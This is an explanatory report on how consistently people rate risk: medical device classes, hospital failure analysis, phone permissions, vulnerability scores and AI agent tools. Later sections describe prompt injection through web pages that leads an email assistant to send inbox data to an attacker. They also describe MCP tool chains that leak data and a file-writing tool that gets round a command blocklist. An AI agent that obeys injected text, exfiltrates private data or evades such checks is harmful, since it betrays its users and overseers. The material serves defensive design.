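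The rater first has to work out what the app is for, which is hard because the app presents the chatbot as a specialist that can advise on particular diseases, while a disclaimer says it provides only general health information. A rater who accepts the disclaimer might decide that the chatbot isn't a medical device. One who goes by the branding will put it in Class IIa or higher, and then has to judge how badly its advice could hurt someone who follows it. The study puts the app anywhere from EU Class IIa to III in one place, and in IIb or III in another.

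A US regulatory expert put the same app in Class II. The difference was reversed for three neurological rehabilitation apps, which were Class I in the EU and Class II in the US. The US expert also counted far more of the apps as medical devices (51 of 63, against 37 of 69 in the EU), but put most of them in Class I, where the FDA often requires little or nothing from the maker.

Some of these differences may come from who classed the apps rather than from the law. Only one person classed them under US rules, and another American might have given different answers, just as the European specialists differed from one another.

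### Four specialists and 69 apps

Freyer and colleagues' European panel comes closest to a reliability study of device classes. Its four members, who included former staff of the Irish and UK regulators, rated the apps independently and in random order, with a written summary of what each class covers. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.40 on whether an app was a medical device and 0.33 on its class, close to the 0.36 between Li and colleagues' human rater and the final labels for agent tools.

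For 19 of the 69 apps, the study could report only a range of classes. Eight of these were ties, with two votes for "not a medical device" and two for Class IIa. Depending on which votes were followed, these eight apps would either fall outside the medical device rules or need assessment by a notified body.

The apps were probably harder to classify than most devices. All used game-like features, many were close to the line between wellness and medicine, and some did not clearly state an intended purpose. The panel also worked mostly from descriptions and screenshots, and downloaded only a minority of the apps. Four experts would surely agree more often about scalpels and heart valves. But agent tools are more like the apps, since they are also new, varied and often poorly described.

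A British study, *Medical Mobile App Classification* (Nwe, Larsen and colleagues, 2020), had a similar result with a different scheme. Two raters sorted 76 apps from a National Health Service (NHS) library into four tiers that set how much evidence an app needs. They disagreed on 34 apps (45%), and kappa was 0.32. One rater put 15 apps in the top tier and the other put seven, but they agreed on only three.

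When the raters reviewed their disagreements, they attributed six to simple mistakes. The rest came from gaps and ambiguities in the tiers or in the app descriptions. For example, a mindfulness app could be a way to manage anxious feelings or a treatment for an anxiety disorder. These uses belong in different tiers, even though the app does the same thing in both cases.

The raters agreed much better (a kappa of 0.79) on whether an app needed extra scrutiny. However, they had to leave out three of the five questions meant to decide this, including how serious the consequences would be if the app failed, because the descriptions didn't contain the answers.

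### How European authorities settle disputes

Apparently no one has published a study in which several national authorities or notified bodies independently classified the same devices, so nobody knows how much official decisions vary. They do vary to some extent, since Freyer and colleagues report that some European authorities refuse to register any app as Class I, while others allow it.

Since 2021 the authorities have had an agreed procedure, called the Helsinki Procedure, for consulting one another about doubtful cases. They publish the answers they agree on in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Manual on borderline and classification for medical devices* (2026), which reached its fifth version in April. The manual isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively. It also can't be used to measure reliability, because it records what the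 authorities eventually agreed and covers only products that someone thought were doubtful.

Agent tools have no comparable way to settle disagreements over risk ratings. If two companies disagree about whether sending email is medium or high risk, they have no one to ask and no list of earlier answers to consult.

### Two hospital teams score the same process

Hospitals also rate the risk of their own procedures, which is closer to what a company does when it rates an agent's tools. A common method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which came to healthcare from the aerospace and car industries. A team maps a process, lists the ways it could fail, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it would be, how likely it is and how hard it would be to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the failures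 with the highest numbers first.

Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested FMEA by having two teams analyse in parallel how the hospital used two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, in adult inpatients. Each team had seven staff from the same NHS trust, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. The teams had the same start and end points, scoring scales and pair of facilitators, and each met four times for 90 minutes.

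The two teams described the process in much the same way. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, and the teams' risk priority numbers differed for all 17.

| Failure | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the test results | 168 | 280 |
| Drug given at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Doctor doesn't write the prescription | 96 | 80 |
| Wrong dose prescribed | 80 | 160 |
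| Drug out of stock | 16 | 210 |
| Drug given to the wrong patient | 12 | 168 |
| Total for the 17 shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |

Part of the gap comes from team 2 scoring almost everything higher. That wouldn't matter if both teams had ranked the failures in the same order, but the rank correlation between their scores for the 17 shared failures is only about 0.4. The unwritten prescription was among team 1's highest scores but was team 2's lowest. Westgard's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012) reports that the teams also didn't agree on the five most serious failures.

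A fixed cut-off would make the difference between the teams worse. *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, which recently used the method, singled out failures that scored 100 or more. With that cut-off, team 1 would have acted on three of the 17 shared failures and team 2 on 16.

The teams' membership may explain some of the gap between them. Team 2 had four pharmacists and included two separate pharmacy reviews in its map of the process, while team 1 had a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step. Two teams are too few to show how typical the gap is.

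Both teams had settled their scores by consensus, which is often suggested as a way to resolve disagreement. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, recommend it because they found that individual members' scores varied considerably, and discussion reveals the reasons. Shebl's result suggests that discussion can produce one answer within a team without bringing it any closer to another team's. Consensus can also hide disagreement within a team. In the radiotherapy study, two physicists first scored the failures separately, but nobody recorded how much their scores differed before the team agreed on final ones.

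Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the teams' predictions with the hospital's incident reports. Over three years, staff had reported 22 relevant incidents. Nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem. The teams had expected most of the failures they listed to happen at least monthly and do moderate harm. But the staff who reported similar incidents mostly thought they would recur about once a year, and recorded little or no harm.

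The teams may have been less wrong than this suggests, because staff don't report every mistake. But underreporting doesn't easily explain why they overlooked missed doses, the failure their colleagues reported most. Fourteen experienced people had spent six hours in meetings about a process they knew well.

### The attempt to rewrite Rule 11

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Rule 11 that makes software Class I by default. Software that informs or drives clinical management would move into higher classes as the situation becomes more serious. The aim is to bring EU classes closer to the SaMD grid. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, quotes a Commission official who called it "very complicated" to put a matrix into words.

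Professionals have already drawn opposite conclusions from those words. The consultancy deGRANDSON expects the vast majority of medical software to fall into Class I. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* says almost all of it will stay in Class IIa or above.

Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) support the second reading in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*. They point out that informing a decision in a serious or critical situation would lead to Class IIa, that non-serious situations also fall under Class IIa, and that the strictest applicable part of the rule would still apply. This leaves very little for the Class I default to cover. They also argue that the line between "informing" and "driving" would now decide whether a product gets any outside review, so misjudging it would matter more than before. The trade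 body COCIR also considers "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" too open to interpretation, and has proposed its own wording.

The Commission seems to expect disputes, since its proposal would write the Helsinki Procedure into law. Makers and notified bodies that disagree about a device's class could ask the national authorities for clarification, and the authorities could consult an expert panel. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report, says that member states broadly welcome the changes to how authorities coordinate, but that several worry about bottlenecks.

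None of this is law yet. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, and Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues expect adoption in 2027 or 2028. Until then, the current Rule 11 applies, along with the EU's software guidance, last revised in June 2025 (European Commission, *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025).

### Can an agent have an intended purpose?

A medical device's class depends on the purpose its maker declares. *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety and performance of medical AI devices?* notes that both sides of the SaMD grid depend on this intended use, whatever technology is inside. An "AI doctor" built on GPT-4 has a device class, though GPT-4 itself does not. Raters know from the declared purpose which patients and decisions to consider, and the regulator can pursue the maker if the product does something else.

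Many agent tools can't be classed this way. A shell, which runs any command typed into it, has no single purpose, and neither does a web browser. If the maker of a shell declared its purpose as "running commands", the rater would still have to decide whether to base the rating on an ordinary command or the worst one. The maker also doesn't know whether a customer will use the shell to rename photos or to manage a hospital's servers.

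The company that deploys an agent does know what the agent is for, so it could make the declaration instead. It might state that the office assistant answers routine email and tidies one shared folder for one employee. A rater could then assess how much harm a wrong deletion in that folder would do. The company would be responsible for keeping the assistant to its stated job. Liu and colleagues' framework already rates whole agents, and a declared purpose would give its raters a common starting point.

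This would work only if the agent's permissions matched the declaration. If the assistant also has a shell that can reach the payroll system, its stated purpose describes only what the company hopes it will do, not what it can do. Device law has a similar problem, as the "AI doctor" and its disclaimer show, and makers have a reason to understate what their products do. The problem is worse for agents because, unlike a hip implant, an agent can take on a new purpose after reading an email.

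Even with a declared purpose, whoever classifies a device would also have to judge how serious a mistake could be, which is much of the judgment Rule 11 requires. Clearer statements of purpose might have helped Freyer and colleagues' specialists agree more often, but nobody has tested this.

Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues say that Europe's proposed reform leaves out agentic systems, although these are moving towards clinical use. They want the authorities to clarify who is responsible for such a system and where the part under assessment begins and ends.

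## Can a permission be rated before anyone knows how it will be used?

A medical device has a declared purpose before anyone assigns it a risk class, but Android, Google's phone operating system, grades app permissions without one. Permission to read the phone's location has the same danger level whether a map app or an alarm clock app requests it. Studies since the early 2010s of how phone users react to these permissions show how much a level fixed in advance leaves out.

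### Danger levels on Android

Two of Android's permission levels matter most to ordinary apps. According to Android Developers, Google's documentation for people who write apps, a "normal" permission poses minimal risk to the user, the system or other apps, so Android grants it automatically at installation. A "dangerous" permission gives an app access to private data, or control over the phone that could harm the user. These definitions have barely changed since 2012. The Android Developers page from that year said that the level both describes a permission's potential risk and indicates how the system should decide whether to grant it.

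Before version 6, Android listed an app's permissions on the installation page, and users had to accept them all or give up the app. To study whether these warnings worked, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online for *Android Permissions* (2012), and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install one. Four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew about the list, and ten didn't know it existed.

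People could read the list and still misunderstand it. In the survey, 302 people each answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow, and only eight got all three right. The marking was strict, because an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of all answers included at least one correct option. When asked about the permission to make phone calls, 30 people correctly chose "place phone calls", and 27 chose "charge purchases to your credit card". Android displayed this permission under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Felt and colleagues suspect that many people relied on the headings, and this one named a type of harm but gave people the wrong idea of what the app could do.

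People find it easier to judge a specific harm. Felt, Egelman and Wagner (2012), in *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One*, surveyed 3,115 smartphone users and ranked 99 risks by how upset people said they would be if they happened. Discussing the risks in their own words, 41 users described the lowest-ranked ones as merely annoying, but said they might seek legal or financial retribution for the highest-ranked ones.

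These 99 risks came from 54 phone privileges, nearly two each. An app that can send text messages might pester a friend or run up a large bill, and a single risk level for the permission has to cover both. The ranking also measures only severity, because the question presented the harm as having already happened.

### The same permission in a different situation

In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million permission requests and took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. In one case, the music app Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location, while the participant was playing Solitaire. Afterwards the researchers showed participants some of these requests and asked whether they would have blocked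 them.

| Situation | Requests discussed | Participants would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user could see the requesting app | 243 | 29% |
| The app was running unseen while the user did something else | 180 | 43% |
| The phone's screen was off | 250 | 50% |

The difference between the first two rows is statistically reliable, but the difference between requests made with the screen on and off could be due to chance.

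Participants most often wanted to block a request because the app didn't seem to need the data. One was happy for a weather app to know their location, while another couldn't see why an alarm clock would need it. The researchers' best statistical model of decisions made with the screen on used the app, its visibility and the participant's identity. Adding the permission type made the model worse, after allowing for the extra complexity.

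Android's levels can still be useful. All 12 permissions came from a list that other researchers had already identified as sensitive, so they differed less from one another than, say, reading text messages differs from making the phone vibrate. The type of permission also mattered more when the screen was off. The result suggests that a level can separate sensitive permissions from trivial ones but does little to predict which uses of a sensitive permission people will accept.

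Wijesekera and colleagues explain these reactions with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. A patient expects a doctor to pass a diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Telling the employer would break the norms of medicine, even though the sender and the information are the same. To judge a flow, an observer has to know the setting, the role of whoever is asking and the type of data, but a permission level accounts only for the type of data.

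Contextual integrity can be hard to apply. The researchers treated a request as a violation if it defied the user's expectations, which they could measure with a survey. But people can come to expect bad behaviour. One person interviewed by Felt, Ha and colleagues had stopped worrying about the location permission because so many apps asked for it. The theory is also about information, so it better explains why an agent shouldn't email the customer list to a stranger than why it shouldn't delete a contract.

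### How well does a first answer predict the next?

From version 6, Android asked users for approval the first time an app tried to use a dangerous permission, then applied that answer to later requests. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) followed 131 people for an average of 32 days to find out how often the first answer matched what they wanted later. About once a day, the phone asked whether the participant would have allowed a request that an app had just made, but the answer had no effect on the app.

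For the median participant, the first answer about an app and permission matched 85% of later answers about the same pair. This figure combines two very different groups. About half the participants (53%) allowed or denied nearly everything, so their first answers matched later ones 93% of the time. The others made different decisions in different situations, and their first answers matched only 64% of the time.

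Taking account of whether an app was visible didn't improve accuracy. In a simulation, a system that asked again whenever an app went from visible to hidden or back would have shown 15.8 prompts per person instead of 12.3 and been no more accurate. A machine-learning model that drew on each person's earlier decisions did much better, correctly predicting up to 96.8% of answers.

The first request can also be unrepresentative of later ones. In the researchers' earlier data, 79% of first requests revealed nothing sensitive, for example because the app was only checking whether the phone had a location service. A user who approves that check may also be approving months of tracking. An "always allow" button for an agent's tool carries the same risk if the agent's first call is harmless.

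### One tool in many settings

The risk of an agent's tool depends on context even more than the risk of a phone permission does, because the tool's inputs vary more. The office assistant's tools, or a shell, can be harmless or disastrous depending on several things that a tool's definition doesn't determine.

| What varies | Milder case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Delete one temporary download | Delete everything on the shared drive |
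| Data | Email lunch plans | Email the customer list |
| Environment | Run a command in a sandbox | Run the same command on a live server |
| Autonomy | A person confirms each deletion | The agent deletes files overnight on its own |
| Chance to undo | Deleted files go to a recycle bin | The tool erases files permanently |

Rating each call separately solves the problem in the first row and often the one in the second. It may not help with the others, because a command to empty a folder looks the same in a sandbox as on a live server.

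Some added context can help a rater distinguish between similar actions. When Claude scored individual tool calls for Anthropic, it could see the surrounding conversation. Calls that planted hidden code to steal access keys averaged 6.0 out of 10, while a group that Claude summarized as security testing that involved stealing credentials averaged 3.3. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, though it may use the same kind of tool as sending out a customer list.

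However, Claude scored each call separately. Anthropic can't reliably link its business customers' calls into sessions, so an agent that deleted one record in each of 1,000 calls could receive 1,000 low scores. Claude also couldn't see checks that happened elsewhere, such as an employee reviewing the agent's emails before they went out.

### Two reasons why ratings differ

Disagreement between raters can come from different judgments about the same situation, or from the same judgment about different situations. Suppose three people rate the office assistant's deletion tool from 1 to 5 and would give these ratings if they knew whether the office had a recycle bin:

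| Rater | With a recycle bin | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 |

Suppose the raters see only the tool's description, which doesn't mention a recycle bin. A assumes there is one and rates the tool 2, while B assumes there isn't and rates it 4. A study would record a two-level gap, even though A and B would agree completely if they knew whether there was a recycle bin. C assumes there is one and rates the tool 4, so B and C appear to agree, although C would rate it two levels higher than B if both knew the office had a recycle bin. Ratings based only on descriptions can therefore make raters seem to agree more or less than they do.

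A simple model separates these effects:

rating = overall average + tool + context + rater + interactions + leftover variation

The tool term is how much riskier than average a tool is across all settings and raters. The context term is how much riskier than average a setting is, and the rater term is how strict a rater is in general. Interactions are the effects of particular combinations that these terms miss. For example, a recycle bin makes deletion safer but not email (tool and context), one rater may be especially strict about payments (tool and rater), and C trusts recycle bins less than A and B do (context and rater). Leftover variation includes raters changing their minds, as many CVSS users did when they scored the same flaw again nine months later.

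If raters of a bare description each picture a setting at random, the variance between their ratings of one tool has two parts:

variance without a stated setting = variance from context + variance from raters

Here the context part includes the interaction between tool and context, and the rater part includes everything that involves the rater, along with the leftover variation. Stating the setting removes the context part but leaves the rater part. Adding more raters instead would make their average more stable, but it would converge on the rating for a mixture of imagined offices, which may not suit any real one.

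An experiment could measure both parts. Researchers might choose 30 tools and write four realistic settings for each, stating what data the agent can reach, who supervises it and whether anyone can undo its actions. They would then randomly split 40 raters into two groups. One group would rate each tool from its description alone and note what situation they had pictured. The other would rate every tool in all four settings, making 120 ratings each, and repeat some of them a month later to show how much each rater's ratings change.

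If the variance between raters were 1.0 for the bare descriptions and 0.4 within a stated setting, about 60% of the original disagreement would have come from raters picturing different situations. Companies could remove much of that disagreement by describing their deployments better. If the variance stayed near 1.0, they would need clearer rubrics or better-trained raters. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on agent tools, so it's unclear how much each cause contributed to the disagreements found so far. For example, when Li and colleagues' human rater scored vaguely described tools higher than the AI models had, that person may have been stricter or may have imagined more sensitive data.

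The 2015 phone study comes closest, since Wijesekera and colleagues modelled the permission, the situation and the person together. A model based only on the participant's identity fitted the decisions much better than one based only on which app made the request. But participants judged requests from their own phones, so each person saw a different set, and some of what looks like personal strictness may come from some participants having more intrusive apps than others. The researchers also found no sign of interactions, though with 423 decisions from 36 people they could have detected only large ones.

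### What happens when users set rules in advance

Because context matters so much, one option is to let the person who knows it set the rules. Yan tested this in August with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through the same 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

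One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule was to go ahead, ask first or never do it.

| How decisions were made | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent deciding |
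|---|---|---|---|
| User approved each action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model chose which actions to refer | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User set rules in advance | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 15 points less than the model-assisted group, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

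Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly put off the decision. When the prompts came, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Part of that gap may reflect who saw the prompts, because people who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts for it. But that can't explain why the rule-writing group blocked less overreach in total, since the total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing rules made people feel the agent was already under control. Yan's data can't show whether it did, though all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

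Before the task, participants had also said how they would handle two examples from each category. In 66 of the 140 cases, they gave the two examples different answers, and 53 of those cases ended in an "ask" rule. Contextual integrity would predict this, because no single answer suited both situations. In another 52 cases, they had answered "ask" to both examples, and nearly all of those also ended in an "ask" rule.

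The categories mixed very different actions. Booking a $35 ride to the airport was part of the task but buying a lounge pass for less wasn't, so even a rule with a price limit wouldn't have separated them. However, every private-data action in the simulation was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of 35 participants chose that rule. They couldn't have known in advance that all of these actions would be overreach, and people writing rules usually don't have that kind of information.

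The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages, so people may have approved things they would refuse in real life. Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. Without them, the result is similar, with a gap of 25 points from the group that approved every action, but only 16 rule-writers remain. Few participants wrote rules that decided anything in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that advance rules can't work.

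### How organisations adjust CVSS scores

CVSS's official way of accounting for context is the environmental score, which a company produces by reassessing the base metrics for its own installation. The NVD scored the Cisco flaw 7.2, but a company whose staff can reach the affected program only from the local network could change Attack Vector from "network" to "adjacent". That change lowers exploitability from 1.23 to 0.90 and the score to 6.8, which moves the flaw from high to medium.

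It is hard to establish how often or how consistently companies do this. Miranda, Coutinho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches* that there are no public data on environmental scores, because the details of a company's systems are usually sensitive. Wunder and colleagues' survey suggests that many companies rely mainly on the unadjusted base score.

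Miranda and colleagues instead compared the NVD's scores with those from other organisations, many of them companies scoring flaws in their own products. The differences can be large. The NVD gave Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, the maximum of 10. The security company Wibu scored it 9.5 in one of its products and 8.6 in another, where an attacker would first need a valid certificate. The NVD scored a flaw called Ghost 10, while Siemens scored it 5.5 in one of its industrial products. By 2023, the NVD and the other organisations differed on at least one metric for about 70% of the flaws that both had scored.

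Some of these differences clearly come from context, as with the certificate. But the scores also come from different raters, and a company has a commercial reason to prefer a low score for its own product. The comparison can't separate these causes. Separating them would require independent raters to score the same flaw in the same named product.

When the NVD has no information about context, it assumes the worst case, so most adjustments will lower the score. If agent tools also started from a worst-case rating, requests for adjustments would usually come from people who wanted fewer restrictions. A company would probably want someone other than the requester to check the claim that deleted files go to a recycle bin.

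### Rating the tool, the call or the deployment

Each type of rating gives the rater different information.

| What gets the rating | What the rater can know | Cost | What the rating misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | What it can do in general | One rating, which many users can share | Inputs, data and setting |
| Call | Inputs and often the conversation so far | A rating for every action, without delaying the agent | Other calls, and safeguards outside the conversation |
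| Deployment | The agent's job, permissions, supervision and backups | Someone's time for each deployment, and again after changes | Which particular call will go wrong |

People can't keep rating every call. Phones in the 2017 study made a sensitive request about every six seconds, far too often to ask the user each time. Users of agents also move away from approving each step. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have switched from approving actions to watching for trouble.

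A model can rate calls much faster, but more detail doesn't always help it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested models from 2023 to early 2025 on 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time from a short, abstract description, but 78% of the time, on average, from the full record of what the agent did. When put in the agent's place, the models acted safely in only 13% of cases.

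The first two figures probably exaggerate the advantage of abstract descriptions. One description said that the agent had deleted files without checking whether they were important, which more or less gives away the answer. The test also included only risky cases, so it couldn't detect false alarms, and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Current models may also do better. Still, the models missed risks more often in the full record, even though it contained everything in the short description. A company that uses a model to rate calls should therefore test it on complete records, including harmless ones.

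Rating the deployment first would reduce the number of calls that need checking. The company could record that the office assistant may email only colleagues and can delete files only in one folder, which has a daily backup. Software can enforce both limits without judging any call's risk. A model or a person could then check the few remaining calls where the inputs matter, such as an email with a large attachment.

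This takes more work than looking up a tool's level in a shared list. Someone has to confirm that the backup works and that the permissions match the record. They also have to repeat the rating when the assistant gets a new tool, even one that seems harmless, because it may change what the existing tools can do.

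## How does a tool's risk change with the other tools beside it?

Someone who rates the office assistant's tools one at a time might call reading the inbox and fetching web pages low risk, and sending email medium. But an assistant with all three tools could pass private messages to a stranger, even if the inbox accepts mail only from colleagues. If it follows a prompt injection planted in a web page, it may search the inbox and email what it finds to the attacker, with each tool working exactly as described.

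The risk comes from using the tools together. The assistant reads outside text from web pages with one tool, looks up private data with another, and sends that data out with the email tool. Removing any of the three breaks this path, so a rater can't single out one tool as the dangerous one. A rater who sees only the email tool's definition also can't know about the path, because the definition is the same whether or not the assistant can read web pages.

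### Why the highest rating and the sum both miss it

A company that needs one risk level for an agent could take the highest rating among its tools or add the ratings up. The table below applies both methods to four sets of tools, using weights from *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for financial institutions. A tool scores 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it only reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes, which here include sending email.

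| Tools | Highest rating | Sum of weights | Complete path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Low | 0.5 | No |
| Web pages and sending email | Medium | 6.0 | No |
| Inbox, web pages and sending email | Medium | 6.5 | Yes |
| 60 tools that only read internal data | Low | 30.0 | No |

The highest rating is medium with or without the inbox, so it misses the path completely. The sum rises by only half a point when the path appears, and the 60 harmless tools get by far the largest total. (AIVSS, which scores a whole toolset as 0, 0.5 or 1, has no place for the path either.)

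Narayanan and Nagaraj call the second fault the "dominance problem", because a long list of harmless tools can outweigh everything else in the score. Their example is an agent that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. A simple formula multiplies its impact (2 out of 10) by its autonomy (1 out of 5) and adds the tool total, which gives 32 and ranks the indexer near the top tier. Their fix caps the tool total at 20 and gives it less weight:

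risk = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool total

The indexer then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 out of a possible 38, well inside the lowest of the three tiers, which covers scores below 15.2.

The cap prevents the number of tools from raising an agent's tier only if the agent's score starts low enough, though Narayanan and Nagaraj say it always does. One agent in their inventory, which values collateral, scores 12.6 on impact and autonomy alone and 15.8 with its tools included, which moves it from the lowest tier to the middle one. Sixteen read-only tools would have the same effect. The cap also lets an agent with four irreversible tools, such as wire transfers, gain a fifth with no change to its score.

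The formula still has no term for combinations of tools. Giving the inbox tool to an agent that already reads web pages and sends email raises the score by 0.2, the same as giving it to an agent that can't send anything. A rater could account for the combination by raising the impact score, but only after noticing what the tools can do together.

Looking for paths by hand soon becomes impractical. An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs of them and 19,600 sets of three. A reviewer who spent one minute on each set of three would need more than eight working weeks.

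### Rules for sets of tools

A quicker method is to ask a few yes-or-no questions about each tool and write rules about the answers. William Enck and colleagues had already proposed this idea for Android apps in 2009. Their service, Kirin, checked the permissions an app requested against a list of dangerous combinations before installing it.

Kirin checked one app at a time. Checking an agent's tools one at a time would miss risks that arise from combining them. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents a security system for agents, gives an example. The system's vetting looks for tools that both read sensitive data and communicate externally. One tool reads database records, and another updates projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each passes because it does only one of those things, but an agent with both tools could copy the records out of the company, so the check has to cover everything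 the agent can use.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives the best-known rule of this kind in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A rater can check each tool for these three properties, which takes 150 yes-or-no questions for 50 tools, instead of examining all 19,600 sets of three tools.

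Some of those questions are easy to get wrong. An ordinary inbox holds both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can send mail to it. Willison also counts any tool that can make a web request as a way to communicate, because the request can carry stolen data. By that standard, an assistant that can only read email and fetch web pages already has all three properties. A rater who treats fetching a page as only reading would count two. One GitHub server that Willison describes combined all three in a single tool.

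The trifecta is about theft, so it doesn't cover an agent that follows a stranger's instruction to delete files. Applied strictly, it also rules out much of what people want from an email assistant.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses both points. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
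- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. In Meta's example of an email assistant, developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it send an email only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. An agent's configuration can also change during a session. For example, it might search the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

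*Zero risk isn't the job*, by Anthropic's deputy security chief, similarly recommends that an email agent with access to web search results should by default only write drafts for a person to review (Clinton, 2026). A fixed rating of the email tool can't express this, because the tool's permission depends on whether the agent also uses web search results.

Willison objected to Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025). Meta's diagram marks untrustworthy inputs combined with the power to change state as safe, but an agent with those two properties can do harm without any private data. For example, a web page might tell the office assistant to empty a shared folder. The rule would cover this case if the folder counted as a sensitive system, but raters might disagree about whether it does. Willison concedes that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

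Raters may also disagree about what "change state" and "session" mean. One rater may say the assistant changes state when it saves a note to read tomorrow, in which case nearly every agent with a memory has the third property. If another rater says it doesn't, text from a web page could be saved in the note and treated as trusted in the next session.

Supervision is a weak point too. Meta warns that users may blindly confirm an action, and in Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action still let through 40% of the overreach. Meta also says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

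### What happened when researchers combined harmless tools

Many MCP tools have a property like one of Willison's three, but very few have all of them. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers. After running the suspicious ones, they confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7%) had at least one of three properties: 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could reach private data and 190 could send data out. Only two tools and two servers had all three. Someone reviewing one server at a time would almost never see a complete path, but many people install several servers on the same agent, and the tools on those servers could form one together.

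To test whether combining tools is dangerous in practice, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools, nine of them by randomly combining tools from different servers. They ran each chain ten times. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, with 36 leaks in the 100 trials overall.

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, offer the clearest evidence that the combination of tools itself causes the harm. Their system, SCAN-MCP, searches the code of an MCP server for harmful chains of up to four tools. It reported 20 chains in a sample of 100 servers, and analysts reproduced 19 of them in a sandbox. When the analysts then ran only the last tool in each chain, from the same starting conditions and with a range of inputs, none of the 19 harmful effects occurred.

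In one of their cases, a second tool can undo a safeguard in the first. The first tool runs commands but refuses any on a list of dangerous commands. It checks the text of each command but not the contents of any file the command runs. The second tool writes files, so an agent can put a forbidden command in a file and then use the first tool to run that file. A rater who saw only the first tool might reasonably have given it a lower risk rating because of the list.

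SCAN-MCP reported 8,422 chains across all 10,121 servers in the study. Zha and colleagues present these as signs of risk, not confirmed flaws. The good result on 20 chains may not apply to the full set, because servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of the reported chains but none of those 20.

Tools can cause harm in combination even without an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a web search about non-compete agreements. No single tool revealed that the user may be looking for a new job, but the assistant infers it from the combined results and tells the user's manager.

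Qiao and colleagues created 1,000 artificial cases in which an agent needed information from two to five tools for an innocent task, and that information revealed something sensitive only when combined. Six AI models completed 98% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tools to 93.4% when it depended on five.

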